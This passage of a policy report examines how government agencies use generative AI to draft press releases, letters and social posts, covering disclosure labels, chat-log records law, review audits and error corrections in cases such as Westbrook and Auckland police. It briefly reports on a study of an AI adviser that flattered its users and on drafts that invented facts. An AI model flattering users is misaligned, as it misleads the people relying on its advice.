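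These findings suggest that an AI label may reduce trust in the information officer more than trust in the release. Students expect a professor to read their essays, and clients pay a designer for the designer's own skill, but few residents think the police chief personally writes the weekly crime summary. The drop in trust may therefore be smaller for an agency, though it could be just as large for a signed letter from the mayor.

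Labels on chatbots appear to reduce trust very little. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people used an AI adviser that tended to flatter its users. A basic notice that it was AI didn't significantly change any perception of the system compared with no notice. Stronger warnings, which explained the flattery, lowered trust slightly but had little effect on how far people followed the advice. An agency therefore has no good reason to fear putting an AI notice on its chatbot, but it can't count on the notice to protect anyone from a wrong answer.

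### Whether it helps to mention human review

Readers may take the label "AI-generated" to mean that AI did everything. Long and colleagues cite experiments by Altay and Gilardi in which most people understood the label on headlines this way. When the researchers explained that AI had only helped with a draft or made it clearer, the label no longer reduced trust.

Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even with softer disclosures, including that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed the output. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins also found an "AI penalty" in an experiment with 547 people, both for AI-assisted messages and for messages written entirely by AI.

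The results may be compatible. An explanation can reassure readers that a headline is accurate without restoring their opinion of the person who took a shortcut. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann trace the loss of trust to the impressions that using AI is unusual, that the user is less committed to the work, and that the result is less authentic. A sentence about checking facts does little to change these impressions.

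A longer label may lower trust more than a short one. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure and a detailed one. The study had only 40 participants, but the detailed version lowered their trust, while the one-line version scored about the same as none. The three-sentence Eastbrook label could therefore reduce trust more than a bare "AI-assisted" tag. The longer label is still better, because the tag would leave residents guessing whether anyone had checked the street name, but agencies shouldn't adopt the longer label expecting it to make them more popular.

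None of these results isolates the effect of naming the reviewer. A resident might plausibly react differently to "Detective Osei confirmed these facts" than to "a human reviewed this", because a named detective has a reputation to lose and can be reached by phone, but this is a guess.

### Disclosure and later exposure

There is less evidence on exposure, but it is consistent. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party revealed the AI use than when the user disclosed it. Disclosure still reduced trust, whether it was voluntary or mandatory, and even among people who already knew about the AI.

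Long and colleagues found much the same with the CDC posts. People who were told only after reading the posts that AI had supposedly generated them rated the CDC as less trustworthy and less transparent than people who were told at the start. They also learned more from the posts, because they read them without a label. The paper is inconsistent about how well early disclosure protects the agency, though late disclosure was worse on either account. According to its abstract, institutional credibility survived early disclosure, but according to its introduction, people rated the CDC's trustworthiness and expertise lower.

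In that experiment, the "late" disclosure came a few minutes afterward, in a survey, from researchers who had nothing against the CDC. In practice, a reporter or political opponent tends to expose the AI use months later, often together with an error. That could do far more damage, or residents could have stopped caring by then.

The experiments also don't cover a department that checked its releases carefully and left off the label because the law allowed it. If a reporter later obtains the chat logs, that department can at least show it followed the rules. Seattle's police couldn't easily do that because they had never written down their threshold. A department that relies on a review waiver should publish that policy before anyone asks for the logs, so that it isn't accused of concealment when the story comes out.

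### Side effects

The most serious risk is that an AI label leads someone to discount a true safety warning. The experiments measured ratings, opinions and memory, not whether anyone evacuated. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes studies of texts that correct false health claims, which are closer to safety warnings. An "AI-written" label made those corrections less persuasive, and strong arguments only partly offset this.

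If a flood warning reaches 5,000 households and an AI label leads even 1 percent of them to wait for confirmation, 50 households lose time. This is another reason to leave the label off short, approved emergency alerts, but it doesn't apply to a notice about next month's water rates, which residents have time to question.

Labels also affect how readers judge unlabeled messages. Wang and colleagues warn that readers may assume unlabeled text is human and trust it too much, even when it is wrong. The people who saw the unlabeled CDC posts made that assumption. If a department labels some of its AI drafts and forgets others, the labels make the forgotten ones more credible. Labeling only some AI messages can therefore mislead residents more than openly saying that the department uses AI everywhere and labeling nothing.

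Many people don't read labels. In the German experiment, the label appeared directly below a text of fewer than 200 words, yet only 159 of the 383 people who received it recalled that the text named a source, and 135 of those correctly identified it as AI. People with more education or more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to do so. An agency that puts its label at the bottom of a message may therefore mainly inform the residents who need the label least.

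The label also gets lost when people pass information on. König and colleagues asked participants to write a message to a friend retelling what they had read, and 17 of the 569 people who wrote one mentioned AI. About half of the 569 had seen the label, so even if all 17 were in that group, only about 6 percent of it mentioned AI. A neighbor who hears secondhand that police arrested Thomas Harlan will almost certainly not hear how the department wrote the release.

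One-time experiments can't measure how residents respond to seeing the same AI label every day for a year. Residents will probably stop noticing it, as people do with cookie banners. That would reduce the trust penalty, but only because they would no longer notice the disclosure that AI was used.

The penalty also gives staff a reason to hide their use of AI. Suppose two information officers use Copilot equally, but only one labels her posts, and only hers attract angry comments about robots. If their supervisor judges them by the comments, she will soon stop labeling. Schilke and Reimann warn that a loss of trust can encourage concealment and punish only the people who comply, even when their work is just as good.

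A mandatory labeling rule doesn't remove the loss of trust, but it spreads it evenly. The agency can build the label into its publishing form so that it appears unless staff remove it. Managers can avoid holding complaints about the label against staff who followed the policy.

### Whether to label when the label costs trust

The best argument for labeling is that people are entitled to know who is addressing them, particularly when the speaker is a government that can fine or arrest them. This argument doesn't depend on the experiments. On this view, an agency that hides its use of AI wrongs its residents even if they never find out, and even if a label would have lowered their trust.

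In Zhang and Nie's study, the rewriting made citizens feel that officials had listened more closely, although they had not. A resident who writes about her late husband's water bill and gets a warm reply will take the warmth as a sign that somebody cared about her letter. If a model added that warmth on request, she has been misled about whether anybody did. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), which used AI to turn community responses into stories, one participant objected to AI that "pretends to be a human and shares human experiences".

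People want a sense of control over government as well as trust in it. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) surveyed people in the UK about AI in tax, welfare and bail decisions. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but left people feeling that they had less control. The survey covered decisions, not messages, so the result applies only loosely here. An agency that secretly used AI to raise its ratings would also deny people the chance to object.

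A loss of trust may be the right result when readers trusted a text because they wrongly thought a person had written it. That argument is less convincing when the label makes readers doubt the text's accuracy. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on AI labels in social media, notes that labels can influence people's judgments beyond what they establish about the facts. In Wang and colleagues' study, readers saw the same article with and without the label, so those who thought the labeled one less accurate were reacting to the label. If someone has traced every claim in the Eastbrook release to a record, a reader who doubts the street name because of the label has become less well informed.

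The main argument against labeling reviewed text is that readers may take "AI" to mean that no person was involved. They may then conclude that nobody is responsible, or that complaining about an error is pointless, when in fact a named employee checked the release and answers for it. On this view, the label draws attention to the tool and away from the person, and the department would do better to print the responsible officer's name and not mention the software, just as it doesn't mention the word processor.

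This objection is strong against a label that reads only "AI-generated", but weaker against one that names the responsible office. The department could put the office's name before the sentence about AI. Some readers will discount the release anyway, as Schilke and Reimann's results suggest. For an ordinary reviewed release, the label will probably cause a small drop in perceived accuracy, and perhaps in how much people remember. That is worth accepting, because residents have a claim to know that AI was used, and because discovery of undisclosed use would probably hurt the department more than the label would. If the department finds that residents are missing a deadline or a phone number, it should make it more prominent before considering dropping the label.

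A label doesn't make AI drafting appropriate for every message. When a chief writes to the family of someone who died in custody, the letter matters because the chief took the time to write it. Disclosing that AI drafted it would be honest but would hurt the family. Hiding it would spare them only until a records request revealed AI's role. The chief should write that letter without AI.

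## Keeping records and testing whether oversight works

A records request can reveal that AI wrote a chief's letter only if someone kept the chat. Records are even more important for supporting a claim that a person reviewed the letter, because the published text may not show whether anyone checked it. If the Eastbrook draft had been correct from the start, the same text would have been released whether the reviewer traced every claim or never opened the draft.

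Agencies often settle for much weaker evidence. Oregon's *Copilot General Usage Policy and Procedure*, which the state circulated as a draft for comment, forbids staff to use Copilot's output without human review. It treats pressing send on an email as a sign that the sender has reviewed the text and stands behind it. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but it doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the text, because the rule counts every sent email as reviewed.

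### What to record

A useful record includes the prompt, the model's output, the sources, the edits, the reviewer and approver, the timestamps and the final text. The prompt shows which facts the employee supplied, which is why the prompts missing from Seattle's police records mattered. Comparing the output with the final text shows what a person changed. The timestamps show whether the reviewer had enough time to check the message, since forty seconds, for example, is too short to trace ten claims.

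Suppose the Eastbrook information officer asks Copilot to cut the approved arrest release down to a Facebook post. The entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Message | Facebook post on the Alder Court arrest, March 4 |
| Tool and prompt | Copilot, 9:32 a.m. "Shorten this release to under 40 words." Approved release attached |
| Model output | "Eastbrook police arrested a man for burglary on Alder Court on Tuesday night. Police ask residents to lock their garages." |
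| Sources | Dispatch log, arrest report, booking log |
| Edits | Changed "for burglary" to "on suspicion of burglary". Restored his release without charge. Cut the advice on garages |
| Reviewer | Priya Nolan, information officer, 9:36 to 9:44 a.m. Detective Osei confirmed the facts by phone |
| Approver | Lt. Carl Weaver, 9:50 a.m. |
| Final text | "Eastbrook police arrested a man on suspicion of burglary on Alder Court on Tuesday night. They released him on Wednesday morning without charge. AI shortened this post, and our staff checked it." Posted 9:52 a.m. |

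Nolan could fill this in within two or three minutes, or less if the publishing form copies the prompt and the times automatically. She could lie in it, but someone can check a specific entry by asking Detective Osei about the phone call or looking up who opened the booking log that morning. An outsider can't do that with a general statement like "All content receives human review", because it contains no details to check.

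### The Bellingham and Everett logs

The investigation by KNKX and Cascade PBS shows how much an outsider can learn from chat logs. Reporter Nate Sanford asked nearly a dozen Washington cities for two years of ChatGPT logs and received thousands of pages, according to his article *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*. The stories, published in August 2025, focus on Bellingham and Everett because those cities answered fastest and most completely, so they may not have used ChatGPT more than the others. Some of the logs end with an employee asking the chatbot how to export a ChatGPT history, presumably after hearing about the request.

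Most of the logs were mundane. Staff in nearly every department used ChatGPT to debug code, format spreadsheets, summarize meetings and soften the tone of emails. They also used it to draft press releases, speeches, policy documents and social media posts, including a lighthearted Instagram post for Everett about the first day of spring.

Several of the drafts went out under a mayor's name, including the drone letter from Everett's mayor and a letter from Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund. Lund's letter supported the Lummi Nation's application for a state grant to hire a coordinator for crime victims. Her assistant gave ChatGPT the state's request for proposals and asked for a letter with some facts about violence in Native communities. About half the sentences in the final letter matched ChatGPT's output fully or partly. Later accounts claim that half the letter was copied verbatim, but the original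 reporting doesn't support that.

An Everett employee used ChatGPT to work on an application for $7 million in federal housing money and to write letters of support for other officials and organizations to sign. Sanford (2025), in *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up*, found that the application included 23 such letters, almost all identical to ChatGPT's versions.

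City officials used ChatGPT just as routinely to reply to residents. When an older man emailed the city of Bellingham to say he couldn't afford his utilities, an official pasted his email into ChatGPT and asked for "a sympathetic response". The draft included the line "I hear your frustration." The city also used ChatGPT to answer emails about parking, traffic and a homeless camp, and the complaint about unplowed streets. When the reporters showed the woman who had sent that complaint her email in the city's chat history, she said she had been "totally dismissed".

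The logs also contain good evidence of review. ChatGPT invented passenger figures for Bellingham's airport, cited a nonexistent state law in a draft policy for Everett's police, and referred a finance official to a document that didn't exist. Sanford reports that staff corrected most of the errors he found. The share of all errors that staff caught is still unknown, because an error plausible enough to get past them could also have got past a reporter.

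A log can also make AI's role look larger than it was. An Everett employee had ChatGPT write a speech for the mayor to give at a transit meeting, but video of the meeting shows the mayor's speech only vaguely resembled it. Without the final text, a reader of the log would have wrongly concluded that the mayor gave the speech ChatGPT wrote.

None of the documents the reporters reviewed disclosed the use of AI, although Washington's interim guidelines called for labels. Everett's mid-2024 staff guidance required a label on AI material released to outside audiences "for the purpose of public policy decision making". The drone letter arguably met that description, but a reply about a utility bill probably didn't. Everett was about to replace the guidance with a policy that recommended citing AI for anything beyond "mere language refinement".

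Bellingham had only a draft policy, and its officials hadn't decided whether to require disclosure. An employee had written the draft with ChatGPT's help, and seven of its ten guiding principles appeared to come partly from the chatbot. The city's IT director said staff had vetted the output.

A later story based on the logs, about a Bellingham employee who allegedly used ChatGPT to favor a vendor for a city contract, led to an investigation there, according to Cascade PBS's *The Newsfeed*.

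### Whether chat logs are public records

Public-records laws give people a right to see government documents, with exemptions. Media lawyer Steve Zansberg explains in the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) that a court would first decide whether a chatbot log is a public record. If it is, the agency has to release it unless it can show that an exemption applies. As of September 2026, no court had published a decision on officials' chats with AI, so most of the law comes from archives, attorneys general and appeal offices.

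State and local agencies' AI chat logs will usually count as public records. Washington State Archives' *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024) treats any prompt or output that relates to public business as a public record. California's definition covers writing that an agency prepares, uses or retains. Choi's *Public Records Act Meets AI* (2026) reasons that prompts and outputs probably both qualify, because employees prepare the prompts and use the outputs. Federal coverage looks narrower. Ramzanali and Mullins warn in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (2026) that agencies which create no records of their AI use effectively shield their decisions from oversight.

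Exemptions are harder to settle, and states have handled them differently. Washington's cities and the Texas Department of Transportation released their logs. Colorado Springs refused to release its mayor's chats, and the US Department of Housing and Urban Development withheld prompts as part of its internal deliberations. Lawsuits over federal agencies' AI records are pending in Washington, D.C., according to a training presentation by the D.C. Office of Open Government (2026).

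Kentucky's ruling is the most troubling for anyone who wants to test human review. A requester asked Louisville for the ChatGPT histories of the mayor's office from January to September 2025, and the city refused. The Kentucky Attorney General's *25-ORD-365* (2025) upheld the refusal, treating the prompts as an employee's preliminary notes and the outputs as drafts. City policy requires a person to review everything AI generates, so the office reasoned that no output could be the final version.

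The ruling therefore allows Louisville to withhold the best evidence of whether staff follow its review policy because that policy exists, and it doesn't discuss whether they followed it. Under the same reasoning, Bellingham could have withheld the log behind its snowplow reply, even though the "draft" went out with only four words added. The resident would have had the reply but no way to learn how the city wrote it. The Attorney General left open the possibility of a different result where no such policy exists.

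Brummett (2026), in *"Preliminary" by Policy?*, a student comment in the Kentucky Law Journal's online edition, draws on the ruling to advise that agencies wanting to limit what they release should require human review and define AI as a drafting aid. Brummett adds that a policy alone probably wouldn't decide a case, and that agencies must not subvert the law's intent. Still, an agency could require human review mainly to keep its logs secret.

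The result was similar in Pennsylvania, where the public broadcaster WITF asked more than two dozen state agencies for ChatGPT logs. The state's Office of Open Records largely sided with the governor's office, which had called the logs working papers and internal deliberations. The state requires a prominent disclosure even when AI wrote only part of a text, according to WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials' AI conversations may be limited* (2026), but without the logs, outsiders can hardly check whether staff comply.

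### Arguments for and against release

The argument for release is that people outside the agency cannot otherwise verify its promises about labels and review. Zansberg adds that the public should be able to see the prompt because it shapes the answer, just as the public can learn who helped form a policy.

However, people think less freely when they expect an audience. A Bellingham employee asked ChatGPT how to persuade the city to fund climate action, and another official asked for help telling a colleague that their work was poor. Staff who expect such questions to become public may stop asking them, or ask them on a personal phone. Logs also contain other people's confidential information. For example, records officers had to redact a Bellingham detective's chats because they concerned an open case.

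Another objection is the time it takes to produce the records. A reporter for the Nashville Scene asked Nashville's technology department for nine months of AI prompts. The search returned 23,063 hits from Copilot alone, and the city estimated that it would need until May 2030 to provide them. A narrower request, for ten days of prompts from the mayor's office, produced 340 files. Some had no date or user's name, and the reporter struggled to connect them to anything the office had published.

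These objections are strong against releasing everything an employee typed, but much weaker against releasing the record of a message that has already gone out. An entry like Eastbrook's is one page long, concerns text the public has already read, and contains little that an employee would have said only in confidence. Agencies should release such entries on request, with private details removed, and states should make clear that the exemption for drafts doesn't cover them. Chats that never led to a message could keep any protection they now have.

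### How long to keep them

An agency can't release a log it has deleted. Washington State Archives' *How Long Do Generative AI Records Need to Be Kept?* (2024) tells agencies to decide how long to keep a chat based on its subject and purpose. They can delete brainstorming chats after a short time, but they must keep chats that help develop an ordinance as long as other records of its development. The archives also advise against saving everything, calling that "a strategy for chaos".

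The software's own settings are much cruder:

| Government | What it keeps | Default period |
|---|---|---|
| Nashville | Archived AI prompts | 10 days, since June 1, 2026 |
| King County, Washington | Copilot chats | 30 days |
| Queensland, Australia | Chats in QChat, the government's chatbot | At least 3 months, with disposal after 6 |
| North Dakota | Copilot prompts and responses | 1 year |

The Nashville figure comes from the Nashville Scene, and the others from King County's *Records Management Guidance Generative AI* (2026), the Queensland Government's *Artificial Intelligence and public records* and North Dakota Information Technology (2025).

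If a resident questioned a press release six weeks later, the chat used to draft it would be gone in Nashville and King County unless an employee had saved it. King County warns its staff that the 30-day setting doesn't replace their legal duties. Its guidance lists a retention period of two years for records of developing a media release and three years for communications with the public about complaints. But it also lists "drafting and editing" as having no retention requirement. Drafting a release in Copilot fits both this category and the two-year one, and employees have an obvious reason to choose the one that requires no filing.

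Other advice also favors deletion. The law firm Schwabe's *Navigating the Digital Tide* compares prompts on their own to browser history, which agencies in Washington needn't keep, but treats outputs differently if employees use them. North Dakota Information Technology tells staff to discard drafts as soon as possible and keep only final versions. This keeps files tidy, but without the drafts, nobody can check whether a reviewer changed anything.

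An agency can avoid most of this by saving the record when it publishes the message and keeping it for as long as it keeps the message. The University of Washington tells employees not to rely on an AI platform for storage and to save elsewhere anything they must keep.

### Personal accounts

Washington's archives apply the same rule to personal accounts as to official ones, so an employee who drafts a city letter in a private ChatGPT account creates a public record there. The state's supreme court had already held in 2015 that work-related text messages on an employee's own phone could be public records.

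Finding the records is harder. The requests in Bellingham and Everett produced no chats from elected officials, although Lund said she had used both ChatGPT and Claude as mayor. She hadn't been logged in, so nothing was saved. She called that work "transitory" and said she now makes sure to log in. She may be right about the law, but nobody can check without the chats.

The D.C. Office of Open Government advises agencies to let employees search their own phones in good faith and hand over the work records, rather than seize the phones. The records officer should document the search. This respects privacy, but it relies on the person with the most reason to hide records. The agency may not know that an account exists. The Seattle Information Technology Department admitted in April 2026 that the city lacked the tools to see and control all the AI its staff use.

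Kingsland's logs came from a free personal account, and the public saw them only because the city manager handed them over. Under a safer rule, staff would draft public messages only in an approved tool that saves chats. If someone uses a personal account, they should copy the prompt and output into the agency's file before the message goes out.

### Why AI detectors can't replace records

An agency without logs might be able to use a detector, which estimates from the wording alone whether AI wrote a text. In the best recent example, *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on British ministerial statements and Swedish motions from before ChatGPT, and on AI-written versions of them. The detector gives each word and pair of words a weight, which is positive if it is more typical of AI, and flags the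 text if the weights add up to zero or more.

They then ran it on 4,209 newer British texts and 13,565 Swedish ones. In Britain, the share of whole texts it flagged rose from 0.13 percent in 2021 to 2.12 percent in early 2026. In Sweden, it rose from 0.03 percent in the 2021–22 session to 6.47 percent in 2025–26. The share of texts with at least one flagged paragraph reached 15.45 percent in Britain and 9.43 percent in Sweden. The team searched the texts for chatbot names and related terms and found no disclosure of AI use.

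The trend in whole texts is convincing, because the detector flagged only one text per country in the earliest period, when AI use was very unlikely. The paragraph figures are less reliable, because the share of British texts with a flagged paragraph rose from 2.35 percent in 2021 to 3.51 percent in 2022, even though nearly all of 2022 came before ChatGPT's release. Some of the later increase could therefore reflect changes in subject or style.

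A small error rate matters much more when someone uses a detector to accuse a particular writer. Suppose a department publishes 1,000 posts, of which AI wrote 200, and a detector catches 90 percent of AI posts but wrongly flags 5 percent of human ones. It would flag 180 AI posts and 40 human ones, so about one in five of its flags would be wrong, and it would miss 20 AI posts. If AI wrote only 50 of the 1,000, the same detector would flag 45 AI posts and about 48 human ones, so more than half its flags would be wrong.

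AI writing is also harder to detect in police posts than in parliamentary texts. Suvanto and colleagues note that detectors misclassify short texts more often. The British statements averaged about 530 words, while the Eastbrook post has about 30. The researchers' detector was also trained on texts that AI had written from a summary, so it might miss an officer's draft that AI had only polished.

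Even a perfect detector couldn't show whether anyone had opened the booking log. It can help an auditor choose which posts to ask about, but the auditor has to check the record to find out.

### Auditing published messages

An agency can measure its oversight by rechecking a sample of published messages to see how many errors reach the public. It can also plant errors in drafts to see how many the reviewers catch.

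For the sample, someone outside the communications office picks messages at random from everything the agency published, including those with no AI label. The auditor checks each one against the original records, as in the seven-step check, and asks for its log entry. A sample of only logged messages would miss those that staff wrote with AI and didn't record. The auditor checks every message that names a suspect or tells people to leave their homes, because these messages are few and serious.

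If the auditor finds no errors in 300 messages, the agency can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 1 percent. If the rate were 1 percent, the chance of drawing 300 clean messages would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A single error in the sample would raise the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6 percent. Even with the 1 percent limit, an agency that sends 400 messages a month could be sending up to about four with errors.

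The calculation assumes that the auditor notices every error. If auditors notice only 70 percent of errors, they can conclude with the same confidence only that the error rate is below about 1.4 percent. At 15 minutes per message, 300 checks take 75 hours, or about an hour and a half a week for a year. A small town that publishes fewer than 300 messages a year can check them all.

The auditor can test reviewers directly by taking real AI drafts, changing one detail in each, and mixing them in with unaltered ones. The changes should resemble the most harmful mistakes, such as a wrong street, a missing "on suspicion of" or no mention that someone was released without charge. Staff should know that the agency runs these tests but not which drafts were altered. The publishing system must block every altered draft, and urgent warnings should never be used in the tests.

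If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the measured catch rate is 70 percent, but with so few errors the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 48 to 85 percent. An agency with 20 faulty drafts a month would release about 10 of them at the low end of that range and about 3 at the high end. Catching 140 of 200 would narrow the range to about 63 to 76 percent, but planting 200 errors at one per working day takes more than nine months.

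A total of fourteen catches can hide a serious weakness, because reviewers may have found all ten wrong details but only four of the ten omissions. In that case, the agency should have reviewers list the key facts before they read a draft, rather than tell them to be more careful. It should also keep the results out of staff appraisals, since reviewers who fear a bad score may look for the planted errors and neglect the rest of the draft.

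An agency that tells residents its staff check every AI draft should publish both results, including the number of messages and planted errors they are based on. A statement such as "Our reviewers caught 14 of 20 test errors" is less comforting than a promise of human review, but it lets residents judge how far to rely on that review.

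## Correcting an error and holding someone to account

Reviewers who catch 14 of 20 planted errors will also miss some real ones, and a resident or reporter may notice those first. The agency then has to correct the message, decide which employee is accountable for it, and sometimes respond to a person whose finances or reputation it damaged. Police in Maine and New Zealand each had problems over a single photo.

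### Westbrook, Maine

On June 24, 2025, police in Westbrook made a drug bust at a home on Brackett Street that led to charges against six people. An officer photographed the seized drugs and asked ChatGPT to add the department's patch to the picture, to show which agency had made the arrests. The officer sent the result to an administrator of the department's Facebook page, who posted it at 7 p.m. on Sunday, June 29. The new picture resembled the original, but besides adding the patch, ChatGPT had put gibberish on the packages and obscured or removed some items.

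Hundreds of people commented, and many suspected the department had used AI. Reed reports in *Police department apologizes for sharing AI-altered photo of seized drugs* that the department replied shortly before 11 a.m. on Tuesday, "this is NOT an AI-generated photo", and assured residents that the picture showed what officers had seized. The department wrote that the packaging was probably foreign and that whoever made it might have used AI to design a knock-off.

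The officer showed Captain Steven Goldberg the original photo, in which the packages had ordinary English text, as Womack reports in *Maine PD apologizes after posting AI-edited drug bust photos on social media*. At 12:50 p.m. the department admitted the alteration and published the original. The admission came nearly 42 hours after the department posted the false photo, but only about two hours after its denial.

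The department's denial was a worse mistake than the officer's. The officer hadn't known what ChatGPT would do to the picture, but the department's leaders could have asked for the original file from the camera before they assured the public that the photo was real. They seem to have believed it was, because drug packaging often carries nonsense text.

The department's apology was much better. In it, the department explained how the alteration happened and conceded that "we should have looked further into the shared image". It also invited reporters to inspect the evidence, according to Tomic (2025), in *Westbrook Police Respond to Allegations of AI-Generated Photo*. But the department blamed "a photoshop app" in the apology, and reporters learned from Goldberg that the app was ChatGPT. Residents needed that detail because ordinary software can add a logo without changing the rest of a picture.

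Guilfoil's authorship rule wouldn't have stopped the photo, because a person took it. The oversight rule would have stopped it when the administrator received the image, if review meant comparing it with the original file. Just looking at the image wasn't enough, since the department said that "none of us caught it". The notice rule would have helped a step earlier, because an officer who had to report using AI would have told the administrator about ChatGPT. The administrator would then have had a good reason to ask for the original, and the department could hardly have issued its denial two days later.

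### The Auckland guitar

On September 16, 2026, police in Auckland posted a photo of an officer and three music store workers with a bass guitar that police had recovered more than three years after it was stolen. The post described the bass as a Fender worth NZ$4,299, but the photo showed the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand. One commenter valued it at $600.

The details come from News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), an AI-written article that draws on reporting by the broadcaster RNZ. The store's manager told RNZ that the bass really was a Fender. Police had told him that it looked "too blurry" in the original photo, so they had used AI to improve it. Police deleted the post after RNZ sent questions. In a statement, they called the photo "genuine" but confirmed that a staff member had used AI "to enhance the focus", against police processes.

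The tool had redrawn the blurred logo as a plausible but wrong one. "Genuine" fairly describes the people and the recovery, but not the logo, which made an expensive bass look like a cheap one.

The police already had a version of the notice rule. Under their policy, staff must label generative AI output and name the tool unless there is a clear operational reason not to. A label would have explained the odd logo to commenters but left it in the picture. The oversight rule would have stopped the post at the final check, because the caption named one brand and the picture showed another. Comparing the picture with the original might have been less conclusive than in Westbrook, since the real logo may have been unreadable. In that case, a reviewer would have had to ask how a blurred logo had become sharp, or call the store. The authorship rule would have made no difference, as in Westbrook.

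Police haven't said which tool the employee used. New Zealand Police say the policy governs generative tools "when tools are approved for use", so someone who taps an "enhance" button on a phone may not realize it applies.

Vancouver's police made a similar mistake in June 2026, when they used software to remove the names of accused people from a photo of seized drugs and cash. Some $50 bills in the edited photo appeared to be marked "20". The police replaced it with the original, cropped to leave out the names (Steacy, 2026, *Vancouver police explain ‘made with AI’ image of seized drugs, cash*). Cropping the photo in the first place would have avoided the problem. The police mentioned only "software" in their explanation, and didn't answer when asked whether they had an AI policy.

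### Answering before knowing

West Midlands Police in England made Westbrook's second mistake on a larger scale. The force had recommended barring supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham. Its report to the city's safety advisory group cited a Maccabi match against West Ham that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told inspectors that the force hadn't used AI to prepare the report, and repeated this to members of Parliament on January 6, 2026. According to Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, another interviewee told the inspectors that the reference to the match came from a Microsoft Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination".

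Guildford (2026) traced the error in a letter to Parliament. An intelligence manager ran the Copilot search on September 5, 2025, and the results were emailed to the commander planning the operation. The false match then appeared in the commander's plan, a briefing on September 17 and the report in October. Guildford wrote that he learned about Copilot on January 9, three days after he testified and 18 weeks after the search. By then the claim had passed between several people, apparently without a note of its source.

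An officer told Cooke that the force had based its key media messages on the report, which wasn't itself a public message. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concluded that the force "failed to do even basic due diligence" on its information. Harris's *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* (2026) reports that the affair forced Guildford out. AI was only part of the problem, since the force had also exaggerated the fans' earlier behavior and failed to keep handwritten notes of a crucial meeting.

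An agency needs to know more to deny using AI than to admit it. One employee with a chat log can confirm that the agency used AI, but before denying it, the agency has to ask everyone who handled the message, including whoever did the research. Until then, it should say only that it is checking and when it will answer.

### A correction procedure

Most of the following steps would have helped in at least one of these cases.

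1. Preserve the original. Save the published version, the comments, the source photo or records, the prompt and the output before anyone edits or deletes anything. Westbrook could settle the matter quickly because the officer still had the first photo.
2. Find out which tool staff used before answering questions about it. With a log entry like Eastbrook's, this takes a minute.
3. Correct the error where it appeared, at least as prominently as the original. Also ask news outlets that repeated it to update their stories, since Tomic noted that some appeared to have run Westbrook's altered photo. For a chatbot, search the transcripts for the same wrong answer and contact the people who received it.
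4. Explain what was wrong, what is right and how the error arose. Name the tool.
5. Notify anyone harmed directly, before publishing the correction if possible. For altered evidence photos, this includes the prosecutor, who may have to tell the defense.
6. Change the step that failed, and check other messages that staff made the same way. Auckland's police haven't said whether they altered any other photos.

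When an error is dangerous, the agency should correct it before working out the cause. For example, if a flood warning names the wrong street, the agency should send the right one within minutes.

The agency should take a false picture down and leave a note in its place, because deleting the post doesn't correct the error for people who already saw it. Someone who saw the Squier on Wednesday and didn't read the news on Thursday may still believe that police overvalued a cheap guitar.

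Suppose the Eastbrook release had gone out with all three errors. The department could publish this at the top of the release and as a new post:

> CORRECTION, March 5. Our March 4 release about an arrest said the garage was on Alder Street. It is on Alder Court. We also wrote that the man we arrested had committed a burglary, which nobody has proved. We failed to report that we released him without charge that morning. AI wrote the first draft, and our staff missed these errors. We apologize to him.

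The correction leaves out Harlan's name, because repeating it would link him to the burglary for people who missed the first post. The original release also needs the correction note, since people who search for his name will find that release.

For the last step, agencies often choose a ban. Goldberg said that Westbrook would no longer use AI for social media posts. In the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, after an AI-edited picture promoting a vaccine showed someone with an extra finger, Premier Tony Wakeham said the government "cannot continue" to use AI on its platforms, according to VOCM. A ban is easy to announce and is right for evidence photos. But the Westbrook officer hadn't asked permission, and an employee who thinks of a tool as a photo editor may not know that the ban covers it. Comparing every photo with the camera file would catch the alteration even if the employee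 didn't realize the tool used AI.

### Who answers inside the agency

The agency answers to the public for every message it publishes, and can't pass that duty to a vendor or a junior employee. Inside the agency, Guilfoil would make the human user responsible for "all errors", but doesn't name a penalty. Taken literally, this rule treats an officer who checked every line and missed an error the same as one who never opened the draft. If managers left no time for checking, it can also make the user a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little control over.

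Discipline should depend on what the person did, and the records from the original review can usually establish that.

| What happened | What the records would show | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer checked properly and missed an error | Sources opened, other errors corrected | Fix the check, with no discipline |
| The reviewer couldn't check | More drafts than the hours allowed, or no access to the records | The manager answers for it |
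| The reviewer had time but skipped the check | Sources unopened, approval within seconds | Coaching first, then a reprimand |
| The reviewer logged a check that never happened | An entry that a witness or another system contradicts | Formal discipline |
| Someone used AI to deceive | A prompt asking for a false result | Misconduct or criminal investigation |

The situation in the last row has been alleged in a real case. An officer in Derbyshire, England, is under criminal investigation for allegedly using AI to fabricate evidence (Beschizza, 2026, *British police officer accused of using AI to fabricate evidence*). The allegation is unproven, and nothing suggests a similar motive in Westbrook or Auckland.

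An honest mistake deserves mild treatment partly because the agency needs people to report their errors. In Westbrook, the officer who had used ChatGPT also supplied the original photo. An officer who expected to be fired might have kept quiet, and the department might have defended the false picture for much longer.

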